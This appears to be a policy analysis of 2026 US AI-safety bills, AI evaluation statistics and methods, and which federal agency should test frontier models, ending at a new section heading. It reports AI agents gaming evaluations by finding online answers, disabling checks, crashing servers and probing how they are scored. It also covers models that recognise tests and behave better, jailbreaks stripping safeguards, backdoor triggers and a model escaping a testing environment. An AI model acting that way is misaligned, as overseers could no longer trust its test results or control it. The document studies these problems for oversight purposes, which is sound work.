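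The negotiators discussed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could also have blocked unsafe models and that the draft would have overridden state AI laws. Even this approach would have required some federal expertise in testing, because the secretary would have needed competent staff to judge the companies' proof.

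The draft thus included both a power that opponents of regulation feared and a limit on the states that many supporters of regulation rejected. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light-touch approach and any preemption of state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. She posted her concerns on X within a day of the first optimistic reports. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted "a rocky road ahead".

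President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies "can self-police". Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote. According to the financial news service Newsquawk's summary of Punchbowl's reporting, Anthropic pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or impose injunctions.

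By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election. The reported disputes were about what officials could do with the evidence, how much the public would see, and whether states could demand more. None was about whether the government should be able to test models.

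## Can AI risk be measured well enough to set standards?

The Senate negotiators argued over what officials could do with test results, but mostly assumed the results would be worth acting on. The bills rest on the same assumption. H.R. 9363 would have a federal center "measure risks", the FRONTIER Act would have auditors weigh a model's catastrophic risk against its benefits, and the MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until it received approval. NIST is more cautious. In January 2026 it asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models, and acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

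Tests can support decisions about some risks much better than others. How well they do so depends on whether the test measures the right thing, how hard the testers tried, how many times they ran it, and whether the model had seen the answers or could tell it was being tested.

### Whether a test measures what it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim people make with it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a Chinese open-weight model, shows why this matters. The center tested the model's safeguards against hacking in two ways. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a software flaw.

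The 30 requests and the ten tasks both test "safeguards", but someone who saw only the results for the 30 requests would conclude that the model resists misuse. The center reported both results and concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with hacking when a request isn't overtly malicious. Real attackers can easily avoid sounding malicious, so the ten tasks are probably closer to what officials want to know.

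The same report includes a biology test that scores whether a model complies with sensitive requests and how much detail it gives, but not whether the detail is correct. That is reasonable for testing safeguards, but it would be a poor test of danger because a model that gave a useless recipe would score the same as one that gave a working recipe.

Problems with AI benchmarks are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, which were chosen from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences using keywords, a language model and manual checks. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the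 papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The exact percentages are a little uncertain, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out tests that companies and governments build for themselves, including many of those that matter most for national security. CAISI does better than the typical academic benchmark in at least one respect, because its GLM-5.2 report gives an error margin for almost every capability score.

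*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends that evaluators state the claim they want to make before asking what evidence it needs. With DualChem, the evidence needed grows quickly as the claims become more ambitious. The claim that the best model answers about 67% of its 600 questions needs almost no further evidence. To claim that the model knows dangerous chemistry, Scale would have to show that the questions cover the subject. A claim about uplift needs a trial with novices.

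Uplift, the subject of NIST's November draft guidance, is expensive to measure. In an invented example, 5 of 50 novices succeed at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure using ordinary sources, and 10 of another 50 succeed using the model. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is about 7 points, so it could easily be luck. Evaluators would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 20%. Recruiting and supervising them might take months, and by then the developer may have released a better model.

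### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing the model may use. If they choose badly, the model looks weaker than it is.

Small choices in how a test is run can change a model's score a lot. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a custom prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that mainly specifies the format of the answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in the system prompt, the software around the model and the limit on how much text the model may process.

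If a law set a threshold of 80% on that benchmark, the same model might score above or below it depending on who ran the test. Developers will work hard to get a high score they can advertise, but a developer that wants a low score on weapons knowledge only has to make a mediocre effort. This is a serious weakness of letting companies run their own tests, as the 2024 review-office bill would have done, because the score doesn't show how hard the tester tried.

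The center checks its setup by reproducing some of the developer's published scores before it trusts its new ones. A chemistry laboratory does much the same when it runs a NIST reference sample through its instrument. This method can catch a faulty setup, but it can't show that the developer's own tests drew out the model's full ability.

The number of attempts also matters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best models finished it six and seven times.

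Even a one-in-ten success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% in 10 attempts and 88% in 20. However, the evaluators point out that the simulated network has no active defenders and imposes no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert somebody. The test could therefore overstate or understate the danger, and it is hard to know which.

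Safeguards complicate elicitation further. CAISI tested the hacking ability of American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but it tested every model with the refusals its developer had trained into it intact. Anyone can remove those refusals from an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

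Attackers may not even need to spend that much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, so an independent replication would be useful.

### What 500 questions can show

Even a valid, well-run test gives an uncertain result. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 independent questions correctly. Its score is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. CAISI reports a very similar result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 81.0 ± 1.8 on 489 SWE-bench Verified problems.

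A comparison between two models is less certain than either score alone because both scores contain errors. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 ± 2.0 on those problems, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73.6 ± 2.8. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.8²), or about 3.4 points. That is twice the gap between the models, so this test does not establish that GLM-5.2 is the better programmer.

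The standard error calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and a model that knows one project well will probably solve most of the problems from that project. In an extreme case, 500 questions might fall into 100 groups of five, with the model getting every question in a group right or every one wrong. Those 500 questions would provide no more information than 100 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 1.8 points to 4.

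NIST's paper on statistical models, AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without saying which kind they mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger population of similar questions. Asking the same questions many times can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain if there are few questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without good evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

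A safety rule usually needs a measure of generalized accuracy, since an attacker won't stick to the benchmark's questions. The paper estimates it with a statistical model that assigns each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. When NIST's staff tried this on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, it usually gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averaging, but it required more assumptions about the questions.

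They also found that the question writers' difficulty labels for one set of science questions correlated only weakly with how hard the questions were for the models. A standard that requires "expert-level" questions may therefore not ensure that they are hard for models, since a question that is hard for a chemist may be easy for a model, and vice versa.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Much of AI safety concerns things a model should almost never do, such as breaking out of its test environment. Testers might run a model 300 times without seeing a failure, and it could still be unsafe.

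If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs let a tester rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, *n* clean runs rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* at that confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails.

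The Kimi K3 assessment contains a result of this kind. The evaluators gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and it never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target. The strongest models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. Kimi K3 is plainly weaker, but if the 41 cases were a random sample of similar flaws, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%. The test also provides little evidence about flaws in other software. According to a letter to the Commerce Department from Rep. Ro Khanna (2026), the same model escaped a testing environment in August. That need not contradict the zero, because a model can sometimes escape a badly configured system without a sophisticated exploit, but it shows that a zero on one test rules out little.

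A perfect score can mislead in the same way. GPT-5.5's score on one of CAISI's mathematics tests appears as 100.0 ± 0.0. The usual formula gives an uncertainty of zero whenever every answer is right, but a model that got 30 independent questions right could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If users made 10 million relevant requests a day, a model with that rate would fail 1,000 times a day. The cost of testing also rises quickly for complex tasks. If one run costs $100 (an invented figure), testing one property of one model with 30,000 runs would cost $3 million, almost a third of the most that CAISI could receive in fiscal 2026.

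The arithmetic also holds only if the test runs resemble real use, and attackers don't pick their prompts at random. CAISI tried 31 public attacks meant to hijack GLM-5.2 when it works as an agent, for instance by hiding hostile instructions in an email, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 held out for less time than American closed models did. A count of clean runs on fixed attacks is therefore very weak evidence that a model will resist a determined person with a new one.

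### Leaked answers and fooled graders

Contamination happens when a model's training data includes a test's questions or something close to them. Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith, because public questions spread across the internet and end up in training data. Developers also tend to adopt whatever techniques raise their scores on popular benchmarks, which has a similar effect even if no questions leak. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models scored significantly lower on them.

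CAISI (2026) found a pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro's results that could have the same cause. On the tests that DeepSeek chose and reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the center's tests, some of them private, it matched a model released about eight months earlier. It scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, compared with 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and 44% on PortBench, the center's private programming test, compared with 60% for Opus.

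The gap doesn't prove contamination, because PortBench may demand a skill that DeepSeek's model lacks, and any company will tend to report the tests on which it does well. DeepSeek was also fairly candid. Its own technical paper put the model roughly three to six months behind the best, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. But the center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. At the least, the gap is a good argument for having somebody other than the developer choose the tests.

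Agents create a newer problem because they can look for answers during the test. CAISI reviewed its own records and found that some models had looked up walkthroughs for hacking challenges online. Others had crashed a server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw, or had disabled the checks in a programming task. NIST divides such cases into solution contamination, where the model finds the answer, and grader gaming, where it earns a high score by exploiting a gap in the automatic scoring.

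CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the remedies. The center now runs its coding tests offline. In hacking tests, agents may install software and visit only approved sites. Other AI models read the transcripts and flag anything suspicious for people to check. The center also rewrote unclear rules. One had barred models from looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new rule allows the source code but not published analyses or attack code.

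During this work the center discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. Scores reported under the same benchmark name therefore came from different test conditions. Neither practice was improper, because the benchmark's documentation stated no clear preference. A voluntary standard could fix this sort of problem with little effort.

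The remedies have drawbacks, though. A hacking test without internet access may underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who have it. And as evaluators close loopholes, agents can look for new ones. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that agents under test had tried to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### What "eight months behind" means

Headlines about CAISI's work usually report the lag between Chinese and American models. The center bases this figure on a method that comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task.

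In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. The center calculates the lag by finding the date when American models reached DeepSeek's level.

This is a sensible way to combine many tests and more informative than averaging percentages. But the scale only ranks models and has no threshold above which a model is dangerous, so the center would have to establish that threshold by other means.

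The lag is also an equally weighted average of five fields, so it can hide a faster rise in the field that matters most. GLM-5.2 matched an American model about six months older in overall ability, but one only four months older in hacking. An official who relied on the overall figure would have been late to notice the smaller gap in hacking. CAISI in September judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

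### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to 100% that it no longer distinguishes between them. Bean and colleagues noted in 2025 that models were quickly saturating the standard benchmarks. CAISI's three mathematics tests are now saturated, with all five models in the GLM-5.2 report scoring between 95% and 100% on each. The report's graduate-level science questions are nearly saturated, with scores from 90% to 96%.

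The hacking tests distinguish between models better. Scores on the benchmark built on the V8 flaws still range from 21% to 57%. But UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack on the simulated corporate network, so completing it no longer distinguishes a few leading models from the rest.

The TEST AI Act would give NIST and the Energy Department two years just to develop testbeds. A benchmark they picked at the start could be saturated before they finished.

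Saturation does less harm when a test is used to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. If every new model passes a good test of whether it can break into a bank, officials still learn that these models can do it. Saturation does more harm to standards meant to compare models or to give warning while a dangerous ability is still growing.

Standardizing the method and regularly replacing the questions would get around this problem. NIST has started on both. In July 2026 it launched a program that tests models on blind data, initially for models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In August it published the draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method that organizations can follow to build evaluations for their own purposes (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)). Replacing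 the questions makes AI standards more expensive to maintain than most, because people have to keep writing new ones, whereas NIST can sell the same reference material for years.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports a research lab's findings that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

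A model can notice that it is being tested without behaving differently. But if it behaves better when it notices, tests can greatly understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, recognizes 80% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognizes. Testers will see a misbehavior rate of 1%. If it recognizes every test, they will see no misbehavior, and even 30,000 clean runs would not measure how often it misbehaves in real use.

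If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results are biased, and repeating the test won't correct them. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion. Both help, but realism gets harder to achieve as models improve, and a model might suspect a test without writing that down. Records of how a model behaves in ordinary use would be better evidence, because there is no test to recognize. NIST published a report in March 2026 on the difficulties of monitoring models in ordinary use. Such monitoring also comes too late to inform the decision about whether to release the model.

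A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of behavior much more than tests of ability. A model can deliberately fail a hacking task it could have done, but it can't fake a working exploit. A success is therefore solid evidence of ability, whatever the model believed about its situation, but a failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

Deliberate backdoors, which CAISI has been instructed to look for in foreign models, pose a similar problem. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in its input. If the phrase were four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10¹⁶ possibilities, far too many to try. The House committee's report warns in general terms that the behavior of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This seems clearly right for backdoors, and it would be equally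 true of an American model.

### How much NIST's guidance settles

The guidance so far covers the easier part of the subject. AI 800-2 explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, but it covers only automated benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, is similar. It leaves out red-teaming, most of what is special about testing agents, and how to interpret the results, which are the parts a regulator would most need.

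Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to address a gap between benchmark scores and performance in deployment. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 runs, using 12 measures of reliability from safety-critical engineering. An airline wouldn't accept a part that works 95% of the time on average without asking when it fails, and the same question applies to agents.

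NIST's ARIA pilot combines several kinds of evidence about an AI system into one index. In its November 2025 report on the pilot, NIST said it was still developing methods for capturing uncertainty and carrying it through to the index. Without those methods, an auditor could compute the index but couldn't tell whether a difference between two systems' scores was meaningful.

Researchers already know enough to write a useful standard for running and reporting tests. It could require evaluators to keep some questions secret and to publish the number of questions, the margins of error, the prompt, the computing budget, the rules on internet access and the state of the safeguards. That would make results from different laboratories comparable, which they often aren't now. A standard for how safe a model must be is a much bigger step, and whether anyone can write one depends on the risk.

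### Which risks testers can measure now

Hacking ability is the AI risk that can be measured best. A computer can check whether an exploit works, and testers can repeat tasks cheaply and write new ones from newly discovered software flaws. A standard could reasonably require extra precautions for models that score above a threshold, such as a set share of unseen flaws exploited. Choosing the threshold would still require judgment, since no test shows how much damage a model with a given score would do on defended networks.

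Testers can also measure ordinary errors in a well-defined job, like sorting disability applications, if they can run enough realistic cases. They can usually measure failure rates around 1 in 1,000. Much lower rates soon become impractical to measure if each run is slow or needs an expert to grade it.

For chemical and biological weapons, a model's knowledge is fairly easy to measure, but measuring uplift, or how much the model helps someone do the work, is slow and expensive. The final outcome can't be tested directly, because nobody will let volunteers finish making a pathogen. Officials will have to infer the danger from substitute tasks, and experts may well disagree about the inference.

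Evaluators can measure safeguards only against attacks that somebody has already thought of. A good score shows that a model resists those attacks, and it goes out of date when somebody publishes a new attack.

The risk of losing control of a model depends on whether it can escape and whether it would try to. Testers can check whether it has the skills, for instance by telling it to break out of a sandbox. But tests can't settle whether it would try to escape on its own as long as models so often recognize that they are being tested.

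Nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, because there is no series of past catastrophes to count and tests of individual abilities don't yield one. More testing would therefore not settle the disagreements that the FRONTIER Act's central standard is likely to cause among auditors.

Most of these tests are better at showing danger than at showing safety. A single working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt. Test results are therefore firmer grounds for restricting or blocking a model that has shown a dangerous ability than for certifying a model as safe. An approval system like the MONITOR Act's needs evidence of safety, so it would have to rely heavily on things other than the model's scores, such as how securely the developer stores the weights, who may use the model and how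 quickly the developer can shut it off.

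## Which agency should measure, and should it also enforce?

The people who know how to test for these risks work in different parts of the government. NIST employs specialists in test design and statistics, the NSA employs hackers, and the Energy Department's laboratories employ nuclear weapons designers and biologists. Congress could put AI testing in any of the three, or in a separate Commerce Department office under a Senate-confirmed official. The 2024 review-office bill proposed such an office, and Trahan's November revision would create a similar one, the Office of AI Security.

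The administration has been arguing over the same question. In May 2026, Commerce officials resisted a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation center in the intelligence community, according to a Washington Post report cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The June order assigned the classified benchmark to the NSA. In October, a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department to justify moving the center's leaders to the White House, Reuters reported.

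### Four possible homes

| | NIST | Separate Commerce office | Energy Department laboratories | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Measurement and AI evaluation; few weapons specialists | Would have to hire its own staff or absorb CAISI's | Nuclear weapons, biology, large computers | Hacking and code-breaking |
| Classified facilities | Appears to rely mostly on other agencies | None yet | Extensive | Extensive |
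| Legal power over AI developers | None | Whatever Congress grants | Controls nuclear weapons information, but not AI models in general | Decides which models the June order covers, but can't demand access |
| Relations with industry | Good; five developers have testing agreements | Untested; it would be their regulator | Research partner of several developers | Close to some developers; others distrust its secrecy |
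| Exposure to political direction | High | High, with some Senate influence over appointments | Moderate | High, and hard for outsiders to see |

NIST's main advantage is that developers are willing to work with it. Senator Budd (2026) called its experts a "trusted resource" for America's top AI innovators, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give NIST's AI center more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI probably wants this both because it respects the center's work and because it prefers a tester that can't punish it. NIST's main weakness is political, since the commerce secretary can replace the center's head at will.

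A separate Commerce office would only partly solve this problem. Senators could question the qualifications of a nominee to lead it and ask for a promise to publish results. But the president could still dismiss the official without the Senate's consent, and the post might stay empty for months. NIST's director is already a Senate-confirmed under secretary, which did not prevent the turmoil of 2026. The better reason for a new office is that Congress could give it enforcement powers without turning NIST into a regulator. Commerce has some experience as a regulator, because its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls.

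The Energy Department has the best claim to testing for nuclear risks. Three of its laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons and have classified computers. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapons design is generally secret from the moment anyone produces it, even at a private company. So a developer can't freely write a realistic test of whether its model could help design a bomb, but the laboratories can. Contractors run nearly all of the department's laboratories, which makes it harder for a cabinet secretary to dismiss their scientists than to dismiss the head of a small federal office, although the department controls the laboratories' budgets.

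The department also has a stake in AI's success. It leads the Genesis Mission, a program President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and several leading developers are partners in it. If S. 2938 became law, the department would run compulsory tests on those same companies' models. It might be reluctant to publish an alarming report about a model its own scientists depended on.

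The NSA is the obvious place to test hacking ability. Defense One reported that the agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos model by May 2026. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) quotes Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, as saying in August that "we want access to all the models".

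But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may find a model useful for the same abilities that would make it dangerous if others had it. The agency could have reasons not to disclose an ability that a neutral tester would report. Developers also have little way to challenge its judgments. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute says a company can decline the early-access program but "can't decline the label" of a covered frontier model. The order requires officials to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

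Anthropic might have a further reason to be wary of showing its model's weaknesses to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The department declared the company a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 after it refused certain Pentagon demands, and Anthropic challenged the decision legally.

No single agency could do all the testing well, and few people think one should. Himes wanted a role for Commerce as well as the NSA, and Budd asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together. Experts can move between agencies, as they do in the TRAINS Taskforce. The choice of host agency matters more for who settles disagreements among the experts and who decides whether to publish the results. NIST is the best of the four for those jobs, provided Congress protects its right to publish, because it has less interest in secrecy than the NSA and less in the success of particular models than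 the Energy Department.

### The transfer study in H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363 would put the center in NIST but leave open whether it stays there. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the committee vote, would let the commerce secretary study whether to transfer the center to another Commerce agency or make it a separate agency within the department. The study would include recommendations to Congress on the center's funding and authority, and the secretary would have to send it to the House and Senate committees within 30 days of finishing.

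This provision is weak. The secretary doesn't have to do the study, and it has no deadline. It also covers only locations within Commerce, so Congress would learn nothing about putting the center in the Energy Department or the NSA. The secretary would be deciding how to organize their own department and would have little reason to recommend giving the center more independence. The Government Accountability Office would be a better choice because it works for Congress and could compare all four locations.

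The bill gives the center's director no regulatory power, but the study could recommend adding some. Congress would have to pass another law to grant it, since the study would not let the secretary move the center or expand its powers.

The substitute also modestly protects the center's work while the center stays at NIST, by requiring its publications to go through the review procedures that NIST's laboratories use, as far as the director finds this practicable. That might help scientists resist a political appointee who wanted to change a finding, but it would not help if the director decided not to publish.

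### Arguments for separating the jobs, and for joining them

Another argument for separating measurement from enforcement is that developers confide more in a tester that can't punish them. Its strength depends on how many of the disclosed flaws get fixed. Suppose developers discover 20 serious flaws a year that no outsider would find. They would tell an advisory center about 16 and fix eight of those. They would tell an agency with the power to punish them about only ten, but it would make them fix all ten. On these invented figures, the enforcement agency gets more flaws fixed, but it would get fewer fixed than the advisory center if developers told it about fewer than eight.

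Nobody has measured either proportion for AI. The case for giving the agency enforcement power is stronger if it can test models itself, because it then depends less on what developers admit.

Separating measurement from enforcement may also protect the science. AI tests become outdated quickly, so a good measurement agency has to keep admitting that its old tests were flawed. CAISI could admit that it had run SWE-bench Verified under different internet rules from other evaluators. If it had blocked a model because of that test, the developer's lawyers would have quoted the admission in court. An agency that expects lawsuits may keep using a bad test for too long, or describe its results with more confidence than is justified.

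The argument for giving one agency both jobs is that an agency that only measures can find a serious danger and have no way to make anyone act on it. A separate enforcer might be too busy to act, or might not understand the test well enough to defend it against a company's experts. Combining the jobs also improves the tests, because people who have to make decisions know which results they need. An agency that only measures might spend a year improving a benchmark that nobody uses to make decisions.

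Both sides can point to American agencies that have faced similar choices.

### Voting systems: several bodies share the work

Congress divided the testing of voting machines among several bodies in 2002, after the disputed presidential election of 2000. NIST helps write the guidelines, and a small federal agency called the Election Assistance Commission adopts them. NIST also assesses private testing laboratories and recommends them to the commission for accreditation. A manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test its machine, and the commission decides whether to certify it. States don't have to use the federal system, but many require at least part of it.

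The arrangement for voting machines shows that NIST can help write detailed standards for a politically sensitive product without judging individual products. When people attacked voting machines after the 2020 election, they mostly blamed manufacturers and election officials. NIST would have been a more tempting target if it had certified the machines itself.

Dividing the work also slows the system, because one part can delay the rest. For about four years from the end of 2010, the commission had too few members to adopt new guidelines, however good NIST's technical work was. It approved a major new version in February 2021 but had certified no machines under it three years later.

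A delay like that would be far worse for AI, because a frontier model can be out of date in months, while a county may keep its voting machines for ten years. It is also much easier to say what a voting machine should do. Testers can feed in marked ballots and check the count, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model would ever help someone make a pathogen.

Another weakness of the voting-system precedent, which AI testing would share, is that manufacturers choose and pay their testers. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an independent clearinghouse to accredit AI evaluators and provide funding. This could keep the useful practice of having one body check testers' competence, while making testers less dependent on the companies they test.

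### The Atomic Energy Commission: a split from promotion

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and protect the public from it. In the early 1970s it held hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its normal cooling water. Some researchers at the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules, and critics accused it of playing down such doubts. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

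The split put measurement and enforcement together and separated both from promotion, so it is closer to a precedent for combining the two than for dividing them. Congress gave the new regulator its own research office so that it would not have to rely entirely on the promoters of nuclear power for evidence.

Nearly every agency proposed as a home for AI testing also has a stake in promoting AI or the companies that make it. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and the tasks of CAISI, its AI testing center, include resisting foreign regulation of American technology. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. An independent commission would have a clearer duty to the public, but none of the leading bills would create one.

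The 1974 split did not solve every problem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator still could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. In later decades critics said it was too cautious, and in 2024 Congress told it to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. An agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but rarely for lost benefits, so an AI regulator could also become too cautious.

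The comparison with AI is weakest on staffing. When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, thousands of experts already worked for the government or its contractors, because the commission had developed much of the nuclear technology itself. Private companies develop frontier AI and employ most of the people who understand it, so a new regulator would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulated.

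### The random-number standard: trust lost without any enforcement

NIST's worst loss of trust in recent decades had little to do with enforcement. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG. In the slides *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2014) wrote that the NSA had provided this method and that, in hindsight, there were many reasons NIST should have rejected or changed it.

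The method uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. Multiplying *s* by *Q* gives a point whose coordinate becomes the output, after the generator drops a few digits. Multiplying *s* by *P* gives the next secret number. This is safe if nobody knows how the two points are related, but whoever chose them may know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take an output, find *sQ* by trying the possible missing digits, and multiply it by *d* to get *dsQ* = *sP*. This reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output.

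Outside researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately built in the weakness. NIST told people to stop using the method and removed it from a draft in April 2014. The final revision followed in 2015 (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015).

Experts had long suspected the method and few products relied on it, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), so the practical harm may have been small. But the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, who helped review the affair, called the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable" in Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. He thought other standards NIST had developed with the NSA also needed critical review.

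In July 2014, NIST announced its advisory board's conclusion that the agency could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to "reject it when warranted". That requires enough experts of its own to recognize bad advice. NIST (2015) responded by directing another $6 million to cryptography and creating an appeals process. It also promised to disclose comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. The House voted in 2014 to remove that duty for encryption standards, as Access Now noted, but the bill did not become law.

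The affair shows that a measurement agency can lose its independence without enforcing anything. It is also a strong argument against the division of work in the June order. The problem in 2014 was that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's advice, and the order makes NIST an adviser whose advice the NSA can ignore.

A bad AI benchmark would be less serious in one way, because it would mainly cause officials to misjudge some models, while the weak random-number method potentially exposed everyone who used it. But a mistake or deliberate distortion in a classified benchmark could last much longer. Outside researchers could find the flaw in the random-number method because NIST had published it, and they can't examine a classified benchmark.

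### Accident investigators: access without enforcement

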